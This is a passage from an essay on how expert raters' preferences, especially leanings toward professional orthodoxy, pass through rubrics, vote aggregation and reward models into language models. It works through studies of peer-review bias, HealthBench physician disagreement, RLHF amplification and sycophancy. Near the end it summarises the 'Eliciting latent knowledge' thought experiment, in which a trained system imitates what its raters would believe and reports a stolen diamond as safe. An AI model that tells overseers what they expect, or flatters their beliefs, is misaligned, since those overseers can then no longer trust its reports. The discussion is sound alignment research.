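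Comparing participants by their politics is a much better test. A source's credibility doesn't depend on the reader's politics, so left-wing and right-wing economists who judge it accurately should apply the same discount. A less mainstream name reduced agreement by 0.046 of a standard deviation among participants on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right. The two discounts can't both be right, so some of these economists misjudged the sources. The far right may have dismissed good scholars, or the far left may have been too trusting of scholars who shared its politics, and the test can't show which. The experiment also mixes orthodoxy with politics, because the less mainstream sources tended to be to the left of the mainstream ones.

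The economists may also have had good reason to consider the source, because most of the statements criticised mainstream economics. Criticism carries more weight from someone with no obvious stake in it, as when a surgeon advises against an operation. Criticism of the mainstream is more surprising from a mainstream economist than from a Marxist, and it may be rational to take more notice of it. Javdani and Chang chose critical statements because they expected them to provoke ideological reactions, so the average effect on ordinary economic claims is probably smaller. By their own rough estimate, only about 15% of the economists they contacted took part.

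When asked how one should judge an argument, 82% of the participants said by its content alone, but an author's name influenced their judgments about as much as it influenced those of the economists who admitted that the author matters. So a developer can't find out whether a rater is impartial by asking.

Training in economics seems to strengthen this bias, or to select for it. *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in ten countries, which found the largest effects among PhD students. According to a summary from the research institute LISER, the PhD students' bias against non-mainstream sources was more than twice that of undergraduates and master's students. PhD students were also the most likely to say that they judged arguments on substance (76%, compared with 55% of undergraduates).

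The researchers tested students at different stages but did not follow the same people through their degrees. Students who already think like mainstream economists may be more likely to stay on for a doctorate, or years of study may have taught them, correctly, whose work tends to hold up. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a panel. If the pattern holds elsewhere, paying more for better-qualified raters may strengthen the panel's lean toward the mainstream.

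### Proposals close to home and far from it

Economists were reacting to names, but *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examined how experts react to ideas with the names removed. The team worked with the administrators of an American medical school's grant competition for research on endocrine diseases (disorders of the hormone system). Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought of it.

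Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own work by comparing the standard medical keywords that described each. Evaluators gave lower scores to work closer to their own. Those who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. After adjusting for some evaluators being stricter than others, the researchers found that the most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 across all scores. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness seems to have caused the lower scores.

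The best-fitting explanation is that experts notice more flaws in work they know well. The evaluators closest to a proposal's field were not the kindest, whereas they would have been if they were promoting their own field. Boudreau and colleagues also did not find them especially severe on proposals that were both close and novel, which one might expect if they were protecting themselves from competitors. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a later PLOS ONE study in which the harshest critiques also often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

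This is good evidence against the idea that experts favour whatever resembles their own work. It is weaker evidence about schools of thought, because keywords record a topic and a method but not a position. Two psychiatrists who disagree about antidepressants would share most of their keywords. Evaluators who were harsh on work close to their own may have been harsh on rivals and allies alike, or mostly on rivals, and we can't tell which from the data. Boudreau and colleagues also cite a study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health that found favouritism toward research close to the members' own. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals, and either could explain the difference in results.

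People usually cite the finding about novelty, but it is less reliable. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. With many statistical controls, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel on a ten-point scale. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for nearly all of this gap. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

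Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so the estimate depends on those controls, which cover factors such as the applicant's publications and the proposal's topic and length. Without them, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, and could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls isolate the true effect by removing other differences. But they had the necessary information for only 689 of the scores. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, which is a small sample for a model with so many controls.

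Even if evaluators do penalise novelty, the penalty may be justified. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals had worse prospects on average. Most bold ideas fail, and the evaluators may have given these proposals lower scores for that reason.

### Journals that accept more novel papers

Six years later, one of those researchers co-authored a study that reached nearly the opposite conclusion about finished papers. In *Is novel research worth doing*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained the review files of 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They rated a paper as more novel if it cited pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together, which they took as a sign that it combined knowledge in an unusual way. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of papers was 5.9 percentage points higher than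 for the least novel fifth.

A paper could be both novel and conventional, since a few pairings in its reference list may be unusual while most are ordinary. Conventional papers did even better than novel ones, and the most conventional fifth had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points above the least conventional fifth. At most of these journals, then, the safest course was to present something new in a mostly conventional paper. *Cell*, one of the most prestigious journals in biology, was an exception, and less conventional work did better there.

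The outside reviewers' figures are the most relevant to expert panels, because the editors made the final decisions. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty over the whole sample, though reviewers at the physics journals mildly preferred it. Most of the preference for novelty came from the editors. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* the difference was 18 points. A rater paid by the hour doesn't share the editors' incentive to take a chance on strange papers that might attract attention.

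The researchers could usually measure novelty only for papers that were eventually published, and about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected are missing. If the missing papers were unusually novel, the study would overstate how well novel papers fare. The novelty measure also does not capture dissent, because a paper could combine two distant fields and reach a conclusion that nobody in either field objects to.

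Other observational work suggests that novelty puts papers at a disadvantage. Wang and Veugelers found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited) than expected, and to be recognised late. Scientists in other fields cite these papers more than average, but those in the same field do not. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises an analysis of some 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers. The delay may reflect resistance to novelty, or unfamiliar work may just need more checking.

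A model by Gross and Bergstrom, which Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss, shows how the same unbiased expert could reject a novel idea as a grant proposal and later welcome it as a paper. An idea is surprising only if the people judging it think it is probably false. When a scientist proposes to test such an idea, evaluators have no evidence yet to change their minds, so they reasonably expect it to fail and fund something else. Once there are results, a surprising idea with good evidence behind it is the most valuable kind, because it changes what everyone believes. In the University of Michigan School of Information's announcement of the study, *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy likewise said that novel ideas may still do badly at earlier and more uncertain stages.

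### From reviewers to raters

A language model's answer is usually more like a research proposal than a finished paper. It rarely contains new data, and a doctor who reads a few hundred words recommending something unorthodox has little reason to abandon a prior belief. Even a fair panel will therefore mark down most unorthodox answers, and will often be right to do so. An answer that sets out evidence the rater can check is closer to a finished paper and should be taken more seriously.

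Answers also have no famous authors, so some of the economists' bias would disappear, though the sources an answer cites could bring it back. If two answers give the same advice about inflation, but one credits a central bank and the other credits a Marxist economist, the experiments suggest that many economists would prefer the first. Language models can have the same bias. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the authors' details on identical papers and found that models acting as reviewers favoured prestigious institutions.

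The harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found toward familiar topics should matter less than a lean toward orthodoxy. Raters often compare two answers to the same question, and an endocrinologist who is strict about endocrinology will be strict about both, so the strictness doesn't affect which one they prefer. A lean toward orthodoxy can affect the choice when only one answer is orthodox.

To estimate the effect of such a lean, suppose that experts' scores for each of two equally good answers vary independently in a bell curve. If the experts lean toward the orthodox answer by a quarter of a standard deviation, as the economists did toward mainstream names, they will prefer it about 57% of the time. If the unorthodox answer is better by a full standard deviation, the same lean lowers its chance of winning from 76% to 70%. These figures are rough, and the size of the lean comes from a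 survey about agreement, but they suggest that it would often decide between two good answers and seldom make a bad answer win.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed experiments on scientific evaluation published through 2025 and concluded that ratings vary systematically with who reviews the work and what they know. The evidence suggests, more tentatively, that reviewers are more reliable at filtering out weak work than at ranking strong work. A panel's taste probably matters most when it compares two competent answers from different schools of thought.

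Reviewers in nutrition and psychology favoured accepted doctrine, as did economists, though the preference was mostly modest. Reviewers may penalise untested ideas in medicine, but they did not penalise novelty in finished papers in biology and physics. None of these experiments tested lawyers or software engineers, two of the groups that AI companies now pay for ratings. Lawyers may be harder to test, because in law the accepted view among courts is often part of the correct answer.

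## Turning many experts' views into one standard

A model learns from more than the experts' own preferences. The developer usually tells experts what to reward before they start rating, and may ask them to write their standards down as a rubric. It then combines several people's ratings of an answer into one label. Each step can produce a standard that is more orthodox than the experts are, or one that none of them holds.

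### Instructions about consensus

Under Google's guidelines, the people who rate its search results should give very low marks to pages that contradict firm expert consensus on subjects such as health. More than 10,000 raters around the world use the same guidelines, according to Google. *Search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) explains that their ratings help the company evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly influence ranking. Google revised the guidelines in September 2025 but told Search Engine Land that the guidance on rating had not changed (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025).

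A search rater who privately doubts the consensus must still mark down a page that contradicts it. Agreement among such raters therefore shows that they followed the rule, but is little evidence of what they think. The rule makes sense for lay raters, who can seldom evaluate vaccine trials themselves. A developer that gave specialists the same rule would lose the independent judgement it hired them for.

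Someone also has to decide whether a consensus exists. A panel of cognitive behavioural therapists might think the question of which talking treatment is best for depression is settled, while therapists from other traditions might think it is still open. Under a consensus rule, the panel could mark down an answer that the other therapists considered balanced.

The published policies of AI companies give more weight to the evidence itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. The document therefore partly serves the same purpose as instructions for human raters. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of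 official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

OpenAI has a similar document. The first draft, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), says the company planned to use it as guidelines for researchers and data labellers. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to answer factual questions by emphasising "positions with the strongest scientific support". On topics with several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance therefore counts separately from evidence, and the passage has no equivalent of Anthropic's explicit permission to depart from official bodies. OpenAI revised the document again that December, adding principles for teenage users announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*.

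Which of the 1995 hormone answers raters prefer would depend on the rule they follow. Under a consensus rule, they would prefer the answer that recommended hormones for the heart, while under Anthropic's wording they would prefer the more cautious one. OpenAI's wording could support either answer, because the recommendation was widely accepted but the evidence for it was weak.

Permission to depart from consensus helps only if a rater sees a reason to use it. A doctor who sincerely thought the observational studies were strong would have chosen the hormones under any of these rules. The same permission would cover a rater who was wrong about the measles vaccine. It is most useful for raters who can assess the evidence, and a developer would be taking a real risk by giving it to a crowd.

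Some instructions favour a profession more directly. On medical, legal and financial questions, the Model Spec tells the model to leave definitive advice to licensed professionals and to add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to see a professional, or both. In one example, where a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model may describe the most likely cause and when to see a doctor, but it breaks the rule if it simply tells the user that they have the condition.

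This is a reasonable precaution, because the model can't examine anyone. But it makes the raters' own preferences harder to identify. The dietitians and psychologists who compared answers for Szymanski and colleagues preferred those that referred people to a dietitian or a therapist. If a panel working under OpenAI's rule showed the same preference, nobody could tell from the ratings whether it came from the panel or the rule.

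### Writing the standard down

In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical answers. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who wrote a rubric for each conversation listing what a good answer should contain or avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks answers against the rubric. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which cover especially important behaviour and recur across many conversations. OpenAI kept these only where several physicians agreed they were appropriate.

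Requiring agreement removes one doctor's mistakes and pet concerns, but also standards that only a minority school would defend. Suppose one physician in five thinks that an answer about depression should explore what the symptoms mean in the patient's life before naming a treatment. If individual physicians write the rubrics, this criterion will appear in about a fifth of them. If it needs the support of a majority of three physicians chosen at random, it will be included only about 10% of the time, falling to 6% with five physicians and 2% with nine.

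The same arithmetic applies when a panel votes on answers. A developer who adds raters to cancel out careless mistakes will also remove a minority school's view more completely, because a majority vote discards both in the same way. This is an advantage when the minority is wrong, but the vote also removes its view when it is right.

Much of what remains after the selection concerns professional conduct, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The researchers asked three language models to classify the requirements in the consensus criteria. By majority vote, the models labelled about 70% as normative, meaning they concern how an answer should handle a situation, and the rest as factual or procedural. The models agreed only moderately, so the percentage is rough. But if it is roughly right, most of the consensus concerns questions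 that evidence alone can't settle, such as how readily an answer should advise someone to see a doctor.

A majority can even assemble a rubric that every member of the panel rejects. Imagine three psychiatrists who each think that a good answer about distress must do two things, but who disagree about which two:

| | States that it is an AI | Suggests professional help | Asks about the user's circumstances |
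|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | Required | Required | Optional |
| Second psychiatrist | Optional | Required | Required |
| Third psychiatrist | Required | Optional | Required |
| Majority | Required | Required | Required |

Two of the three psychiatrists support each criterion, so the rubric requires every criterion, although none of the psychiatrists does. An answer that fully satisfies the first psychiatrist therefore loses a third of its marks. Philosophers who study group decisions call this kind of result a discursive dilemma. It can make a standard stricter than its writers intended, even though each vote looks fair.

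### Criteria that don't match the scores

Rubrics also depend on whether experts can describe how they judge. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals generated from patents. Three researched language technology and six worked in the IT industry. The experts completed a questionnaire about their professional background, their criteria and their reasons for the scores they gave some sample proposals.

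The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, score proposals as each expert would, using an editing technique that leaves most of the model unchanged. When they supplied only an expert's background, the edited model matched the expert's score exactly 20% to 39% of the time, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it by two percentage points for the other. In the worst case, it fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the experts' reasons as well did not reverse the pattern.

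Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may have been rationalisations. When some experts scored proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were unchanged, so the scores the model had to match were themselves inconsistent. A small model may also handle longer instructions badly. The study tested one editing method on one model, and a stronger model might use the same criteria better.

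If the finding holds more widely, a rubric could be more orthodox than the people who wrote it. The standards a profession already teaches are probably easier to write down than an experienced expert's sense that an odd idea might work. The edited models matched experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time on average, but their scores for innovativeness only 4%. A rubric with the same weakness would reward sound execution but leave out much of what the experts valued in a new idea.

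But a written rubric could also be fairer than the experts who wrote it. A rubric based on how Javdani and Chang's economists said they judged arguments would leave out the author's name, even though the name influenced their actual judgements. A poor match between the criteria and the scores is therefore a problem only if the scores were the better judgement. The business proposals had no known outcomes against which to check this.

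### Three psychiatrists and one average

Developers often have experts score answers against a rubric, then take the mean. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, examined what averaging does when the experts have different ideas of good care. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice examples.

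Their agreement was still poor. The researchers measured it with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer conveys the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

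In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

- Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and was content with answers that avoided active harm.
- Expert B cared most about whether an answer would encourage the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure.
- Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a model can't know these, C gave high boundary scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional.

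Very few answers contained such a reminder, and C gave 332 of the 360 (92%) a score of 2 for boundaries. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy, and gave 170 answers a 4. C gave 163 of those answers a 2.

For any of these 163 answers, A's score of 4 and C's score of 2 average to 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks the answer deserves. A thinks it handles its limits well and C thinks it omits something essential, but a 3 describes an answer of middling quality. Adding B's score gives a mean of 3.33 if B gave a 4, or 2.67 if B gave a 2. The three-way mean matches someone's score only if B gave a 3.

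Other rules would give different results. If the developer took the middle score, or a majority vote on whether the boundaries were adequate, B would decide all 163 disputed cases, because B stands between the other two psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues rightly call the choice of rule a policy decision, since it determines whether the standard follows one psychiatrist's judgement or a compromise that none of them proposed.

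C's view would have almost no influence if the developer turned the scores into comparisons. In about 85% of the possible pairs, C scored both answers 2 for boundaries. C has no preference in those pairs, and including C's scores in the average lowers both answers equally, so A and B decide the winner. C's complaint is that nearly all the answers lack the reminder, which a ranking of those answers can't show. To capture that complaint, the developer would need to include answers with the reminder or ask C to write one.

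The developer's instructions might have settled the dispute before anyone rated an answer. OpenAI's Model Spec accepts either a disclaimer or a recommendation to see a professional, which is close to A's position. In one example, a user says they might kill themselves, and the Spec lists a reply beginning "I am not a therapist" as a violation. Psychiatrists who followed that wording would probably agree more often, but the data would no longer show C's objection.

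Averages can also favour an answer that nobody likes best. Suppose one answer gets a 5 from A and a 2 from C, a second gets a 2 from A and a 5 from C, and a third gets a 4 from both. The third has the highest mean, 4 against 3.5 for the others. That may be a good result if the answer combines what is sound in both approaches. But the answer may also have scored well because it left out anything that either psychiatrist could object to.

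The study is at best suggestive evidence about schools of thought. C's boundary scores are far too regular to be random errors, and C gave a clear reason for them. But with only one person for each approach, the study can't separate the influence of a school from that of individual temperament. To show that a school exists, researchers would need to find that several raters who share a training or theory agree with one another more than with outsiders. The study is also limited because all three psychiatrists trained in the United States and none rated the same answer twice.

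The paper's account of C as consistently strict also conflicts with its description of the scales. It describes every scale as running from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, but interprets C's average scores of more than 4.7 on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw the most harm. If 5 was also the best score on those factors, C saw the least harm of the three. The dispute over boundaries would remain, but C would look like someone with one firm requirement rather than a severe critic in general.

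### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

HealthBench offers a much larger sample. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of its physicians on whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion they judged, a rate similar to that of the clinicians OpenAI hired to judge its answers about distress.

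The researchers then split the variation in the judgements by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, which was at the level of the individual case. The low figure for physicians seems at first to show that it hardly matters which physicians a developer hires.

But the 2.4% measures only general leniency, which is how often a physician decides that a criterion is met across everything they judge. Suppose physicians judge 100 answers about knee pain against the criterion "recommends a suitable treatment", and 50 answers recommend early surgery while 50 recommend physiotherapy. Half of the physicians approve only the surgery answers, and the other half approve only the physiotherapy answers. Every physician approves 50 answers, so the analysis would find no difference between physicians. Two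 physicians from opposite groups would disagree about every answer, but the analysis would count all of that disagreement in the leftover part.

The small figure does rule out a large group of HealthBench physicians who were consistently much harsher than their colleagues. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of disputed cases changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

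They also allowed for physicians who apply particular criteria more strictly than others do, as Expert C did with boundaries. This accounted for roughly 8% of all the variation, about half of the share previously attributed to the criteria, and left the 81.8% unchanged. Some of that 8% could come from schools of thought that read a criterion differently, but it could equally come from individual physicians' own interpretations. HealthBench's anonymous records don't show which school each physician belongs to.

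Disagreement is also only part of the 81.8%. The analysis had no separate term for the answer, so the leftover part includes cases where both physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and another did not. The dispute rate can be used to roughly separate the two. The variance of two physicians' judgements is 0.5 when they disagree and zero when they agree. With 22.5% of cases disputed, the average is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the total variation, and differences between answers that the physicians agreed on make up roughly 20%.

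Part of the disagreement must also be due to chance, but no physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier diagnosed as borderline and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were even roughly as inconsistent, schools of thought would explain much less of the disagreement than the size of the unexplained part suggests.

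Another result counts more directly against rival schools as the main cause. Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of the conversations that a separate group process had labelled medically ambiguous, meaning that more information from the user would not resolve the uncertainty. This was almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. If rival schools were the main cause, one would expect physicians to disagree most on questions that medicine has not settled. They disagreed on 28.0% of conversations where the user had left out information or phrased the question unclearly. Developers could probably prevent some of those disputes by giving raters fuller scenarios.

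However, the labels came from agreement among physicians. If most physicians considered a question settled but a minority school did not, the process would probably have labelled it free of uncertainty. A criterion can also be easy to apply to an unsettled question, because two physicians who disagree about whether a treatment works can still agree that an answer mentioned the uncertainty.

Nearly all the cases (94.1%) had only two physicians voting, so a dispute was usually one against one, with no way to tell which held the minority view. The physicians also judged only whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was a good one. A physician who thinks models send people to hospital too readily can still confirm that an answer recommended going to hospital, and HealthBench would record this as agreement.

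## How a panel's leaning is learned and amplified

However a developer pools its experts' judgements, a mild leaning in the resulting labels can pass into the reward model almost unchanged and then grow much larger when the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

### From 60% of ratings to 98% of answers

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links choices to scores. It gives every answer a reward and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between them (the reward of A minus the reward of B):

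chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance. Rearranging the formula gives the gap as the natural logarithm of the odds, which is how a reward model turns choices into scores. Suppose two answers about depression are equally good and a panel picks the orthodox one 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(1.5) = 0.405 in favour of the orthodox answer. The ratings don't show that the answers were equally good, so the panel's leaning raises the orthodox answer's reward just as higher quality would.

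The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. A number called β sets the penalty's strength. In the standard solution to this trade-off, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller β makes the multipliers more extreme, which increases the optimisation pressure.

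If β = 0.5 and the reward is 0.405 for the orthodox answer and 0 for the other, the multipliers are exp(0.81) = 2.25 and exp(0) = 1. If the model initially gives each answer half the time, multiplying each starting share by its multiplier gives 1.125 and 0.5. The orthodox answer's new share is therefore 1.125 out of 1.625, or 69%. The table gives its share in four cases, all from an even start.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
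|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers, panel picks the orthodox one 51% of the time | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Equally good answers, panel picks the orthodox one 60% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Same leaning, but the unorthodox answer is better by 0.3 | 53% | 55% | 74% |
| Same leaning, but the unorthodox answer is better by 0.5 | 48% | 45% | 28% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the panel's own split. As β falls, whichever answer the panel prefers takes over.

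In the third row, the unorthodox answer has an advantage of 0.3. A panel with no leaning would choose it 57% of the time, and a model trained on that panel's ratings at β = 0.1 would give it 95% of the time. But the leaning of 0.405 towards the orthodox answer exceeds that advantage by 0.105, so the model gives the better answer only 26% of the time. In the last row the advantage is larger than the leaning, and stronger pressure helps the better answer. A leaning therefore does most harm when rival answers differ in quality by less than the leaning. A leaning like the economists', enough to make a panel pick the orthodox answer about 57% of the time, would make the model give that answer 94% of the time at β = 0.1.

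Real training follows this formula only roughly. Developers often stop before the model reaches the predicted endpoint, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Starting with equal probabilities is also artificial. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer, possibly because longer texts are less probable. The table is a better guide to broad groups of answers, such as all answers recommending a particular therapy, than to two specific texts.

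With no penalty, a model that maximised its reward would always give the answer that 51% of raters preferred. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which encourages variety and is designed to make the model's split between answers match the one implied by the reward model. In their experiments it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. This penalty would keep a minority school's answer from disappearing, but the 60% leaning would remain. On a factual question, it would also preserve wrong answers in proportion to how many raters liked them.

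### From the user's belief to the panel's

Shapira and colleagues prove a general theorem about how training changes behaviour, and apply it to sycophancy. They consider all the answers that the starting model might give to a question, and some behaviour those answers may show, such as endorsing the user's false belief. The change in how often the model shows the behaviour equals the covariance between the behaviour and exp(reward/β), divided by the average of exp(reward/β). Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. (The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger value means more pressure.)

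This method gives the same result for the worked example. At β = 0.5, the two multipliers, 2.25 and 1, average 1.625, and their covariance with whether an answer is the orthodox one is 0.3125. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.19, the 19-point rise from 50% to 69%.

Under weak pressure, the direction of the drift depends on whether answers that show the behaviour receive a higher average reward than those that don't. Its size also depends on how evenly the starting model split between the two kinds of answer. If the model already gave the orthodox answer 99% of the time, the same training would add only about half a percentage point.

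Strong training pressure can reverse the drift towards orthodoxy, because rare answers with very high rewards come to dominate the model's output. Suppose every orthodox answer earns 1, while nine in ten unorthodox answers earn 0 and the other one, which is brilliant, earns 3. Orthodox answers earn more on average, and if they start as half of the model's output, their share rises to 55% at β = 2. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.5, it falls to 15%, because the model mostly gives the brilliant unorthodox answers. A panel that leans towards orthodoxy but rewards exceptional dissent highly might therefore do less damage than its average ratings suggest, provided the starting model sometimes writes such answers.

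Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the ratings. Only comparisons between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it can create the gap. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the ratings, the right measure is the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. Counting wins isn't enough, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

Most of this applies to a professional panel too. The theorem covers any measurable behaviour in an answer, so it applies to endorsing the panel's belief more firmly than the evidence allows, just as it does to endorsing a user's false belief. The reward model again learns the preference from pairs that contain one orthodox and one unorthodox answer. If both answers in every pair are orthodox, it will learn little about orthodoxy from the panel's ratings, however strongly the panel believes in it.

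Shapira and colleagues' explanation of why raters are biased applies less well to orthodoxy, because an orthodox panel favours the same conclusion whoever is asking. They suggest that raters may choose answers that agree with the user because agreement seems more supportive, or because the raters share the user's misconception. Only the second reason applies directly to orthodoxy. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, and that using separate raters would reduce it. Separate raters would probably make little difference on a panel of cardiologists, since a second cardiologist is likely to hold the same professional beliefs.

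The researchers tested the theory on factual questions. They added a sign to each question that the user held a mistaken belief, then had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones.

The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which is a simple form of optimisation pressure. Choosing from more answers made the result sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured the mistake, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of the drift. However, the researchers used ready-made reward models and did not examine the ratings behind them, so the claim that biased raters produce a biased reward still rests on the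 mathematics. They also did not test professional beliefs.

### A penalty for orthodox answers

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses the user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common, while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. If the two answers about depression were equally good, a similar penalty of 0.405 on the orthodox one would cancel the gap and leave the model at 50%.

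The same rule falls short when the unorthodox answer is better. If its advantage is 0.3, the learned gap is only 0.105, so the penalty is 0.105 and the model again stays at 50%. An unbiased panel would have moved it to 95% in favour of the better answer at β = 0.1. To match that result, the developer would have to subtract the whole leaning of 0.405, but the developer can't separate the leaning from real quality by looking at the panel's ratings. The penalty also doesn't correct any leaning the model already had, so a model that started at 90% orthodox would stay at 90%.

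The penalty requires a way to detect when an answer endorses the orthodox belief, and a set of questions on which that belief is known to be false. Detection may be manageable, because textbooks and guidelines describe the orthodox answer and an LLM judge could look for it. Choosing the questions is much harder. Penalising every orthodox answer would weaken sound advice about measles vaccines as well as the overconfident advice about hormones in 1995. If the profession chose the questions, it would leave out those it wrongly considered settled.

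A narrower penalty might work if the developer applied it only where independent reviews have found weak evidence for the favoured answer, and penalised overconfidence instead of the conclusion. But Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector can exploit its errors, especially since an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing. For example, a model might learn to mention a rival therapy in one sentence and then recommend the usual one for the next five.

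They have not tested their penalty in a full training run, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score before choosing the best of several answers.

### Predicting approval instead of reporting the truth

Anyone who penalises particular answers is assuming that the model is otherwise learning to tell the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) question that assumption in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, arguing that a system trained on people's judgements may learn to say what people would believe, even when it has the information to do better.

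In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show, including when a thief has tampered with the camera. Its designers want it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

Two different systems could pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers are identical as long as the people watching are right. If a thief later steals the diamond and fakes the video, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

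A system that simulates its raters has an advantage over a truthful one when the raters make predictable mistakes, because it can copy those mistakes. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 medical claims and gets 50 wrong, all because of a belief common in the profession. A truthful system matches 950 of the labels, while a system that predicts doctors' beliefs could match all 1,000. If the 50 errors were random slips, neither system could predict them and both would match about 950. Experts presumably make fewer mistakes than a crowd, but training on the mistakes they share still rewards a system for imitating them.

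This shows only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which a training method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two systems training would produce. They find it plausible at first sight that a system would report what it has already worked out, and imitating a panel might take more effort. But pre-training has already taught a language model to predict what doctors write, which gives it a head start on imitating them.

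The argument also matters only where the model has better information than the panel or uses information better. To do better than the panel on the hormone question in 1995, a model would have had to give enough weight to the fact that women who took hormones tended to be healthier to begin with, which some epidemiologists had already pointed out in print. Training a model to match the panel would have encouraged it to ignore them.

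### Evidence that raters' opinions reach models

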